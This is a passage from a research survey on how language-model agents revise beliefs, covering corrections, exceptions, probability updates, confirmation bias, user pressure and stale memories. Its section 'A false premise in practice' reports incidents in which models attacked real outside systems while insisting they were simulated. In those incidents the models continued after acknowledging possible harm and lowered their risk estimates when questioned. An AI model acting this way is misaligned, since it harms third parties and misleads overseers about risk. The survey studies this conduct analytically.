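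### Corrections and repeated revision

A correction can require an agent to restore a possibility it has ruled out. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which the model sees groups of three numbers, each marked "yes" or "no" for whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists every candidate rule that is still possible. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers rise" and "the sum is above 10", and the group 3, 8, 1 is marked "no". Its sum is 12, so the model should rule out the second candidate and keep the first. If a correction then changes the mark to "yes", the model should drop "the numbers rise" and restore "the sum is above 10".

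The researchers also added evidence that didn't change the answer, to test whether the model would keep a correct list. They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run was wrong, so the failure rates below are high by design. The other puzzle involved finding faults in an electrical circuit.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Hidden rules: changed a correct list | Hidden rules: failed after a correction | Circuits: changed a correct list | Circuits: failed after a correction |
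|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 47.0% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 62.7% |
| Instructions for tracking evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| Trained on hidden rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 21.4% |

Explicitly instructing the model to reconsider every candidate after a correction did not help. Reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap between the model's list and the correct one reduced both errors. It also carried over to the other puzzle much better than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning did to other tasks. This may be because both puzzles require listing the possibilities that fit all the evidence.

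Without training, models failed more often when more turns separated the mistaken evidence from its correction. An agent that learns at step 80 that a figure from step 5 was wrong is therefore more likely to fail than a model solving these short puzzles.

*AGM-Bench* used 2,400 invented scenarios to test whether seven models follow the postulates of the AGM theory. All seven usually accepted new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they often changed more beliefs than the new information required, including unrelated ones. Over a series of revisions, they both kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two early reasoning models, did better than standard chat models on a single revision but got worse more quickly over a series. Reasoning may therefore help less over a long trajectory than in a two-step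 test like the priority task.

### How far an exception should reach

An agent that correctly gives up a conclusion still has to decide which others to give up with it. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) gives the example of a theory that birds fly, challenged by the observation of a penguin that doesn't. The table shows three ways to add an exception when the theory covers two penguins and some other birds.

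| Exception covers | Observed penguin | The other penguin | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed penguin | Prediction withdrawn | Still predicted to fly | Still predicted to fly |
| All penguins | Prediction withdrawn | Prediction withdrawn | Still predicted to fly |
| All birds | Prediction withdrawn | Prediction withdrawn | Prediction withdrawn |

All three resolve the conflict with the observation, but the first keeps a bad prediction about the other penguin, and the third discards good predictions about other birds. The purchasing agent faces the same choice if it learns that a clerk filled in one of Supplier B's arrival dates from memory. It could discount that date, every date the clerk entered, or the whole delivery log. One such date is not enough to decide which is right, so the agent should find out how the clerk usually records dates.

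Cooper and colleagues built a large set of problems from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. Their main test has 336 tasks. In 300 of them, a model must supply a missing fact or rule. In the other 36, it must add an exception that removes the challenged prediction and leaves every other prediction in place. A program checks this by recalculating everything that follows from the changed theory.

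Two of the six models tested solved every task under two prompt styles. Of the other four models' 1,054 failures, 652 were answers in an unacceptable form, 366 were answers that ran out of space, and only 36 were valid answers that missed their target. No valid exception damaged any of the other predictions.

These results are weak evidence about whether models choose exceptions of the right size, because a model could pass by making an exception for the observed case alone. A simple program that did this also solved all 336 tasks. The test rejected 34 of 36 overly broad exceptions that the researchers wrote to check it, but it can't detect exceptions that are too narrow. The researchers are developing a version that adds related cases whose predictions should also change. In the bird example, a model would then fail if it still predicted that the other penguin flies.

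### Changing a probability by the right amount

New evidence often calls for a different probability, even when it doesn't overturn a conclusion. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on medical records. Each model estimated the probability that a person had diabetes from some of their measurements, then again after seeing the rest. The researchers also asked each model how likely the new measurements would be if the person did or did not have diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been.

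The second estimate typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model (an average squared difference of 0.06 to 0.25). Some of this gap could come from the models' answers about the measurements, since it is hard to estimate how likely a particular set of blood readings is. But those answers don't affect how well the two estimates predicted the actual diagnosis, and for six of the seven models, the second estimate predicted it worse than the first, even though it used more information.

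In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain used poker to study how the size of a change in belief relates to the strength of the evidence. They had Llama-3.1-70B play against one opponent and estimate what kind of hand the opponent held, then compared 1,084 of these estimates with exact calculations. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. This is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Most poker hands are weak, so a weak hand is a good guess unless the opponent's bets strongly suggest otherwise.

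Llama-3.1-70B changed its estimates as the opponent acted, but the changes were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the changes that Bayes' rule required. They were roughly the same size whether the evidence was weak or strong. An agent with the same fault would change its estimate about as much after a rumour about Supplier C as after a signed delivery record. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, so this single result is weak evidence about current ones.

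Pal and colleagues also tested whether models acted on their own probabilities. They asked the models for the chances of future events and had them bet on the same events at market odds. Across all versions of the test, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. This mismatch might be reasonable, because market odds are themselves evidence that could change a model's estimate, but the prompt told the models to bet according to their own beliefs.

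### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

An agent that chooses its own tests may never meet evidence against its hypothesis. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models in a version of a well-known psychology experiment. The model proposes three numbers, learns whether they fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and repeats. The models showed confirmation bias, tending to look for evidence that would support their current guess.

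Suppose the model guesses that each number is two more than the one before, when the actual rule is that the numbers rise. Testing 6, 8, 10 gets a "yes" under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change the model's confidence. Testing 1, 2, 3 would get a "yes" under the actual rule but a "no" under the guess, so it would show that the guess was wrong. A model that only proposes numbers that rise by two can get a "yes" every time without learning which rule is right.

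This is a simple stand-in for scientific research, where experiments are expensive and their results less clear. But the same problem can arise in ordinary agent work. A coding agent that blames a bug on the database connection might run only tests that use the database, and these would all fail whether the cause was the connection or some other part of the program. One test that doesn't use the database would be more informative.

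### Pressure without evidence

A user can also push a model to change its answer without offering any evidence. Xu and colleagues added three kinds of remarks to their puzzles. Some encouraged the model's own prediction, some appealed to authority to override the evidence, and some created stress, for instance by setting a deadline. None of the remarks changed the correct answers. In 83.7% of cases in the hidden-rule puzzle and 95.4% in the circuit puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B was right without the remarks but wrong with them in at least one of three runs. Appeals to authority were the most harmful.

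Part of this effect may be chance, since the same model often changed correct lists without any pressure. Larger models also made mistakes, with error rates between 20% and 47% for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus in a smaller test of hidden rules with irrelevant remarks. These results show that pressure can make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but not that pressure influences models more than evidence does. Showing that would require testing the remarks against evidence of known strength.

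Training on the evidence alone made Qwen3.5-9B more resistant to pressure. The training on hidden rules included no such remarks, yet it lowered the model's failure rate to 18.6% on the same puzzle and 34.9% on circuits. Resisting pressure may therefore depend partly on being able to work out what the evidence supports.

A user who objects without explaining why may well be right, as when someone who runs the warehouse says a delivery date is wrong. Pal and colleagues therefore told models that their answers were incorrect and measured whether they were more likely to keep answers they had been confident in, rather than whether they kept every answer. A score of 1 means the model's behaviour was perfectly consistent with its confidence, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1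 8B scored −0.89, so it gave up its most confident answers most readily. Telling models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others generally improved scores modestly.

### A false premise in practice

Agents have already harmed real systems because they failed to revise a premise. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The premise was reasonable at the start, but later evidence that their surroundings were real should have led them to abandon it.

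The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, described the results as simulated in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%. The 79% is not an ideal standard, because the copies didn't see the instruction about a simulation, which was legitimate evidence. But the model also interpreted signs of a real system as proof of an elaborate simulation, so hardly any ordinary result could have counted against its premise.

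A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the system was real. At one point in the incident, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with the stronger signs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. It fully abandoned its original course only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22% of replays.

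At another point, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. Even at 5%, continuing would be worthwhile only if the harm to a real target were less than 19 times as large as the benefit of continuing the exercise. Across all the cases where the model admitted possible harm and Anthropic pressed it in this way, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

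The model seems to have kept going partly because of its own preceding activity. A reminder to act only on the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came in between.

Two other models acted on different forms of the false premise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it. An internal research model did test whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it later realized its mistake, but in most replays from that stage it carried on.

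Anthropic also revised one of its own conclusions. In July, it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered that claim too strong to base on what the models had written about their beliefs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of a separate incident in July 2026, also involving Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people.

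These replays were simulations, so the model was right when it concluded that its targets were simulated. The attacks alone can't show that it was willing to harm someone it believed to be real. But the reasons it gave were invalid, and the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's written reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

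## Recording and stating conclusions so that they can be revised

A model that has to reread a long trajectory to work out what a conclusion depended on often gets it wrong. Developers can make this easier by having the agent store that information when it reaches the conclusion. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes contain only the sentence "Supplier B was the most punctual", and a month later the agent learns that warehouse staff filled in the delivery log from memory. The note doesn't mention the log, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider the ranking. A fuller record might look like this:

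| Field | Example | What the agent needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Supplier B had the highest share of on-time deliveries in March | Comparing it with new findings |
| Confidence | 0.76 | Deciding whether to act or check further |
| Evidence for | The delivery log | Noticing when the conclusion loses support |
| Evidence against | A trade article ranks Supplier C first | Reweighing the conclusion if someone confirms or corrects the article |
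| Assumptions | "Reliable" means "on time"; every order left a delivery record | Finding what to revisit if an assumption fails |
| Date | 4 April, from March records | Telling past facts from current ones |
| Open questions | When do staff write down arrival times? | Choosing the next search |

Three recent designs each store part of such a record.

### Rewriting a belief state after each search

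Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes an agent that estimates the probability of future events. It keeps a belief state, a short record containing a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and open questions. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question, the history and the newest search result.
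2. In a single reply, it rewrites the belief state, explains why the probability changed and chooses the next action.
3. The program carries out the action. Because the tests use past events, it filters out web pages from after the forecast date.
4. The program adds the belief state and the new result to the history.

The agent submits its forecast when it is ready, or after ten steps. In one run, it had to predict whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then learned that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and went up to 65%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. It stayed at 65% for seven steps, then submitted a forecast of 28% because the site seemed to use fixed map images that can take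 years to update. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. Four other runs on the same question missed this point about the map images, and the average forecast of all five was 57%.

Murphy tested the agent on 400 questions, five times each. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Model | Score without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval for the change |
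|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The gains came mainly from prediction-market questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. Its five runs also produced more similar forecasts. Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 did not benefit. In a separate comparison, the full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.3, compared with 69.9 for a simple baseline built from market prices and past frequencies.

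The model rewrites its probability without calculating it, so Murphy also tried a version that uses Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The program then updated the log-odds of the probability *p*:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{r_t(\text{yes})+0.5}{r_t(\text{no})+0.5}$$

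Here *r* is a rating, and α reduces the weight of each result because several results may repeat the same information. With ratings of 8 and 3 and an α of 0.35, a result multiplies the odds by about 1.36. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the rewritten belief state, even though Murphy tuned α on those same questions. The model's ratings are apparently too poor a substitute for real likelihoods.

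A belief state can fail by leaving out the reason for a conclusion. Murphy tested a version that kept only the latest belief state and the newest search result. Discarding older results did no measurable harm over ten steps. This version scored 75.1 on 92 questions, compared with 72.7 for the version with the full history, a difference that could be chance. But one clue in the WorldAtlas run was the form of a web address, a detail that a summary could easily omit. And if a summary included the 65% estimate but not the presidential order, the agent would have no reason to lower the estimate if the order were withdrawn.

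### Keeping past doubts in memory

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) have the agent give its confidence and a written reason with every action, and both stay in its context. They call this uncertainty-aware memory. Matsnev used it for the agents with remembered scores in the clarification tests described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues' second mechanism makes the agent reflect when its confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.85. The agent rereads its own reason for doubt and generates three new proposals that address it. The program scores each distinct action by adding up the confidences of the proposals for it and dividing by three. If two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to search the desk, with a confidence of 0.95, opening the drawer scores 0.50 and searching the desk scores 0.32. The agent carries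 out the highest-scoring action and stores it with its new confidence and reason.

The table shows results on 140 household tasks and 140 shopping tasks. ECE compares the confidence at the last step with the outcome of the task.

| Method | Household: success | Household: ECE | Shopping: success | Shopping: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
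| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |

Memory alone improved calibration far more than success, adding only three successes on household tasks and three on shopping tasks. Most of the extra successes came from reflection. The "reflection only" agent discarded its confidence and reasons after each step. Keeping them added two successes on household tasks and six on shopping tasks. These gains are small, and in Matsnev's tests remembered scores did not raise average success.

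Stored confidence can be inflated from the start, as it was in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, and reflection can inflate it further. Zhang and colleagues describe "delusional confirmation", in which an agent that is going to fail starts with low confidence, then invents a plausible justification during reflection and becomes much more confident, for example moving from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent stores the 0.9, and later steps treat a doubtful action as safe. Storing the earlier 0.5 as well would at least show that the agent's confidence rose without new evidence.

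Reflection can also make an agent abandon a correct action. One agent correctly identified a pen on a desk, but on reflection treated it as a possible pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. The full system solved 20 more household tasks than the ordinary agent but failed 5 that the ordinary agent had solved.

The threshold works only if the confidence numbers are on the right scale. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent's confidence can look acceptable on standard measures and still be badly scaled for use with a threshold. For example, halving every number leaves AUROC unchanged but would make this agent reflect at every step.

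### Checking what a conclusion rests on

A program outside the model can store the links between conclusions and their support, much as a truth maintenance system does. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model, called the interpreter, to read each message in a conversation and classify it as one or more of eight operations, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. An ordinary program then updates a dependency map, which links each claim to the claims it depends on and labels it active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

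To check a new statement, the program finds its entry in the map and follows the links to every claim it depends on. The statement passes only if all of those claims are active or resolved. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links in the other direction and lists everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly. In one example, a team chooses collaborative editing software, partly because nobody has confirmed a need for long-running documents. If someone later confirms that need, the program flags the choice of software but not a separate decision about access rights.

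The researchers compared models that read the whole text, models that searched it for relevant passages and models that received the relevant active claims from the map. In the first test, facts changed seven times, and a model had to judge a conclusion correctly after every change. In the second, it had to answer questions by combining several facts from a long list in which more than a third of the facts were later replaced.

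| Test | Model | Whole text | Search | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven changes | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Seven changes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| Combining facts | GPT-4o | 6.0% (shortest list only) | 13.0% | 73.8% |
| Combining facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better without help. On long everyday conversations, the map scored 0.249 on questions about something the speakers had later revised, compared with 0.202 for search. The two methods were about equal on the other questions.

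The program follows the recorded links exactly, but those links can be wrong if the interpreter misreads a message. On the first benchmark's simple texts, GPT-4o missed only 6 of 4,361 relevant withdrawals. Real discussion is harder to interpret. In a 13-message conversation written to resemble engineers tracing a fault, four messages changed which claims stood or what the engineers were considering. Claude Sonnet 4, the best interpreter overall, identified exactly the right operations for those four messages only 30% of the time, and GPT-4o 50%. If an interpreter treats "It's reversed: A causes B" as a new idea instead of a correction, the old claim stays active, and everything that depends on it still passes the check.

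The map can also flag conclusions that still have enough support. If one entry lists both the delivery log and the gate records as support for Supplier B, withdrawing the log makes the entry fail, even if the gate records are enough on their own. To avoid this, the interpreter would have to record two separate arguments for the same claim. A flagged conclusion therefore needs another look, but it may still be supported.

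Building the map also takes many tokens. The interpreter used about 97,000 tokens for a list of about 6,000, and the shorter prompts saved that many after 16 questions. Building the map may not be worthwhile for an agent that expects to use its conclusions only once.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

All three designs depend on someone or something noticing that new information matters. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 conversations in which a later remark overturns an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. In half the conversations, the two remarks concern the same fact, as when a user mentions living in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, which includes the broken leg example, the agent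 has to work out that a change in one fact affects another.

The researchers ask the agent three questions about each case. In one, they ask directly whether the old information still holds. In another, they assume that it does, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last is an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, that the agent can answer well only if it has noticed the change.

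| System | Direct: same fact | Direct: related fact | False premise: same fact | False premise: related fact | Request: same fact | Request: related fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| LightMem (memory program) | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
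| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| CUPMEM | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a memory as out of date when asked, but it mostly went along with a user who assumed the memory was still current. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the false-premise questions and still answered 99% of those wrongly, so retrieval was not the main difficulty. When the new information first arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old entry too, but it marked only 3.3% of the old entries it retrieved as needing an update.

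CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, makes that decision when it stores new information. It marks each affected memory as still valid, out of date, replaced or unknown. It also checks related topics, so if a user moves to another city, it checks whether the stored commute still applies. It then answers only from memories that are still valid. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 8.7% overall on its own and 68.0% with CUPMEM. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, so marking a memory as outdated does not ensure that the agent plans accordingly.

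Every question in STALE concerns an overturned memory, so STALE does not penalize a system for discarding memories too readily. Some of the changes are also only probable or temporary. A broken leg rules out cycling for a while, but the user may well go back to it. An agent should therefore keep an old memory and mark it with the period it covers. The grading rules in *PACMI* (2026), another system for outdated memories, allow an agent to use an old record as evidence about the past and penalize the agent only if it presents the record as current.

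### Vaguer claims that are more likely to be true

A person reading the agent's report seldom sees its records and has to rely on its wording. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, propose expressing doubt by making a claim less specific. If an agent is unsure that someone was born on 8 May 1994, it can say that they were born in 1994. The method has four steps:

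1. The program asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning.
2. It starts with the most common answer and adds others, closest in meaning first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. For each set of answers, a model writes a single statement meant to cover all of them and exclude the rest.
4. Using questions with known answers, the program works out how many of the 100 answers a statement must cover to keep errors below a chosen rate.

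The last step provides a statistical guarantee:

$$\Pr(\text{error rate} \leq \epsilon) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the calibration data lead to a setting where more than 10% of statements are false. The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to each statement, and it holds only if new questions resemble those used for calibration. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range.

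The guarantee does not ensure that a statement is useful. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown. For Miguel Díaz, it gave the full birth date, then only the year, and at a higher level the almost uninformative statement that Díaz was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate". Accuracy scores can hide this problem because the researchers chose not to penalize vague answers.

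A vague claim works best when it still helps with the decision. Suppose the agent gives Supplier B a 55% chance of being the most punctual, Supplier C 35% and all others combined 10%. The answer "B or C" is 90% likely to be right, and the manager can then compare those two. The agent should still store the separate probabilities. If it later rules out C, B's probability rises to 0.55/0.65, or about 85%. An agent that had stored only "B or C" would conclude that B was certainly the most punctual.

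### Words for doubt and the cost of hedging

English has many ways to express doubt without changing the claim itself. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (2025) lists adverbs such as "probably", verbs such as "believe", and auxiliaries such as "may" and "must". The paper tested whether models can choose among these expressions by using short stories that controlled what a speaker had reason to believe, since quizzes about facts do not test this skill. The models' word choices were limited and unreliable.

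How an agent words an inference matters for later revision. "The lorry must have arrived on time" usually means the speaker has inferred it, while "the lorry arrived on time" suggests a direct report. If an agent has only inferred the arrival but writes the second sentence, a reader may not realize there is an inference to check.

A model could use words for doubt in its own way and still be informative if it used them consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often models' answers were right when they came with a given expression. These accuracy rates held for similar questions but were inconsistent across different kinds of question. A reader who has learned how far to trust a model's "probably" on geography therefore can't assume it means the same on medicine. Numbers are less ambiguous, though Jiang and colleagues point out that "an 80%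 chance" may describe how sure a model is rather than how often it is right.

Hedges are useful only if they distinguish doubtful claims from well-supported ones. Suppose 18 of a report's 20 claims are well supported and 2 are doubtful. If the agent writes "may" in all 20, the manager has to check everything or ignore the warnings, and if it hedges none of them, the two doubtful claims look as safe as the rest. Constant doubt also uses computation in the agent's own work. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reflection threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 in a test with full history, the share of steps on which the agent reflected rose from 36% to 77%, while success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased reflection further but slightly reduced success.

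The agent should state well-supported claims plainly and save its warnings for doubts that could change a decision. It should also name the source of each doubt so that the reader can try to resolve it. For example, instead of telling a manager that "Supplier B may have been the most punctual", the agent could write, "Supplier B was the most punctual according to the delivery log, but staff may have filled in the dates from memory." The manager would then know to ask the warehouse about the dates.
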